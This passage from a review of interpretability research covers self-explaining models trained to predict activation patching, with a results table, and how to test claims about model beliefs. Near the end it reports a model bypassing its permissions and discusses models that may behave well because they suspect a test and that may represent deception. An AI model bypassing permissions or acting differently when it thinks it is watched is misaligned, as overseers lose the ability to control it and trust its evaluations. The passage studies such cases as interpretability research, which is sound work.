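Im and colleagues present their work partly as an answer to CHIVE's negative result, because it shows that activations can reveal effects that the text does not mention. The two results are compatible because Im and colleagues chose the change, ran the model on both prompts and altered its activations, while CHIVE's predictors had to judge whether an edit would matter without running anything.

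### Training models to report on their own internals

Experiments on activations can be informative but laborious, and a model might learn to predict their results. Li and colleagues trained models to do this for activation patching. The trained model, which they call the explainer, receives a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", a description of where the patch goes, and the activation to insert. It predicts whether the answer will change, and to what. In a second task, the model under study answers an exam question that contains a hint, and the explainer predicts what would happen without the hint.

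The table shows how often explainers got both parts of the prediction right. "Llama" refers to Llama-3.1-8B in the patching task and to its instruction-tuned version in the hint task.

| Task | Model under study | Trained on itself | Other model, trained on it | Itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Patching | Llama | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% | 30.2% |
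| Removing a hint | Llama | 18.2% | 33.1% | 21.0% |

Training greatly improved the predictions about patching, and each model predicted its own results better than the other model did. But the explainers apparently relied little on the activation. Without it, Qwen's self-explainer still got 59.9 percent right and Llama's got 45.2 percent. Most of their accuracy must have come from other information, such as how the model usually answers and where a patch tends to have an effect.

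With hints, Qwen predicted Llama's answers better than Llama did, and training slightly lowered Llama's own score. Li and colleagues argue that both models still have an advantage in explaining themselves, because each explains itself better than it explains the other. They attribute Llama's poor results to its limited ability at this task.

In a third task, explainers described what activates the features of Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge scored the descriptions out of 100 by comparing them with existing labels. Llama-3.1-8B's own descriptions got 76.2, those from its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, got 77.0, and those from Qwen3-8B got 70.3. These scores fit the objection that a model describes itself well because the explainer and the target are similar, rather than because the model introspects.

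Training also changes the explainer but not the model under study, so a "self-explainer" describes the model it was before training. That's enough for someone who wants to understand an existing model, as long as they run the original alongside the explainer. But if a company deploys the trained version instead, its answers about patching may not be accurate for the deployed model.

### Choosing a method

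Anyone who wants to change a reply, or to know whether part of a prompt affected it, should edit the prompt and sample new replies. Neither the parent nor a developer deciding which line of the instructions to rewrite needs to know what the chatbot's neurons are doing. Finding out how the model processes the change, such as whether it represents the child as a dog, requires an experiment on its activations, and the first step in that experiment is still to find a good edit. Reading activations is a reasonable place to start when searching for something that fine-tuning may have hidden in a model.

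It is hard to tell whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test if it never said so. Suppose a model refuses to leak a document in a scenario where the company has an obviously invented name. A researcher could use a realistic name instead and count the refusals again. If the model refuses less often, the name mattered, but this may be because the model found the realistic company more trustworthy, not because it took the first scenario for a test. If the number of refusals stays the same, the model may have recognized the test from some other clue.

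Reading the activations might reveal that the model represented the scenario as a test, which can't be observed directly by editing prompts. But it would not show that this representation caused the refusal. To test that, the researcher could suppress the representation while the model runs and see whether the model still refuses. They would also need to make equally large changes to unrelated activations as a control, and check that the model still understood the rest of the scenario.

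Reports on new models often contain claims about what a model believed. Karvonen and colleagues give the example that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". They point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have obeyed the permissions if it had thought the bypass illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. They recommend testing such claims by changing the prompt or the activations where possible, and treating them as only suggestive when the sole evidence comes from reading activations. Researchers often take these readings after the model has acted, so a representation of deception may mean that the model recognizes what it has just done rather than that it planned to deceive.
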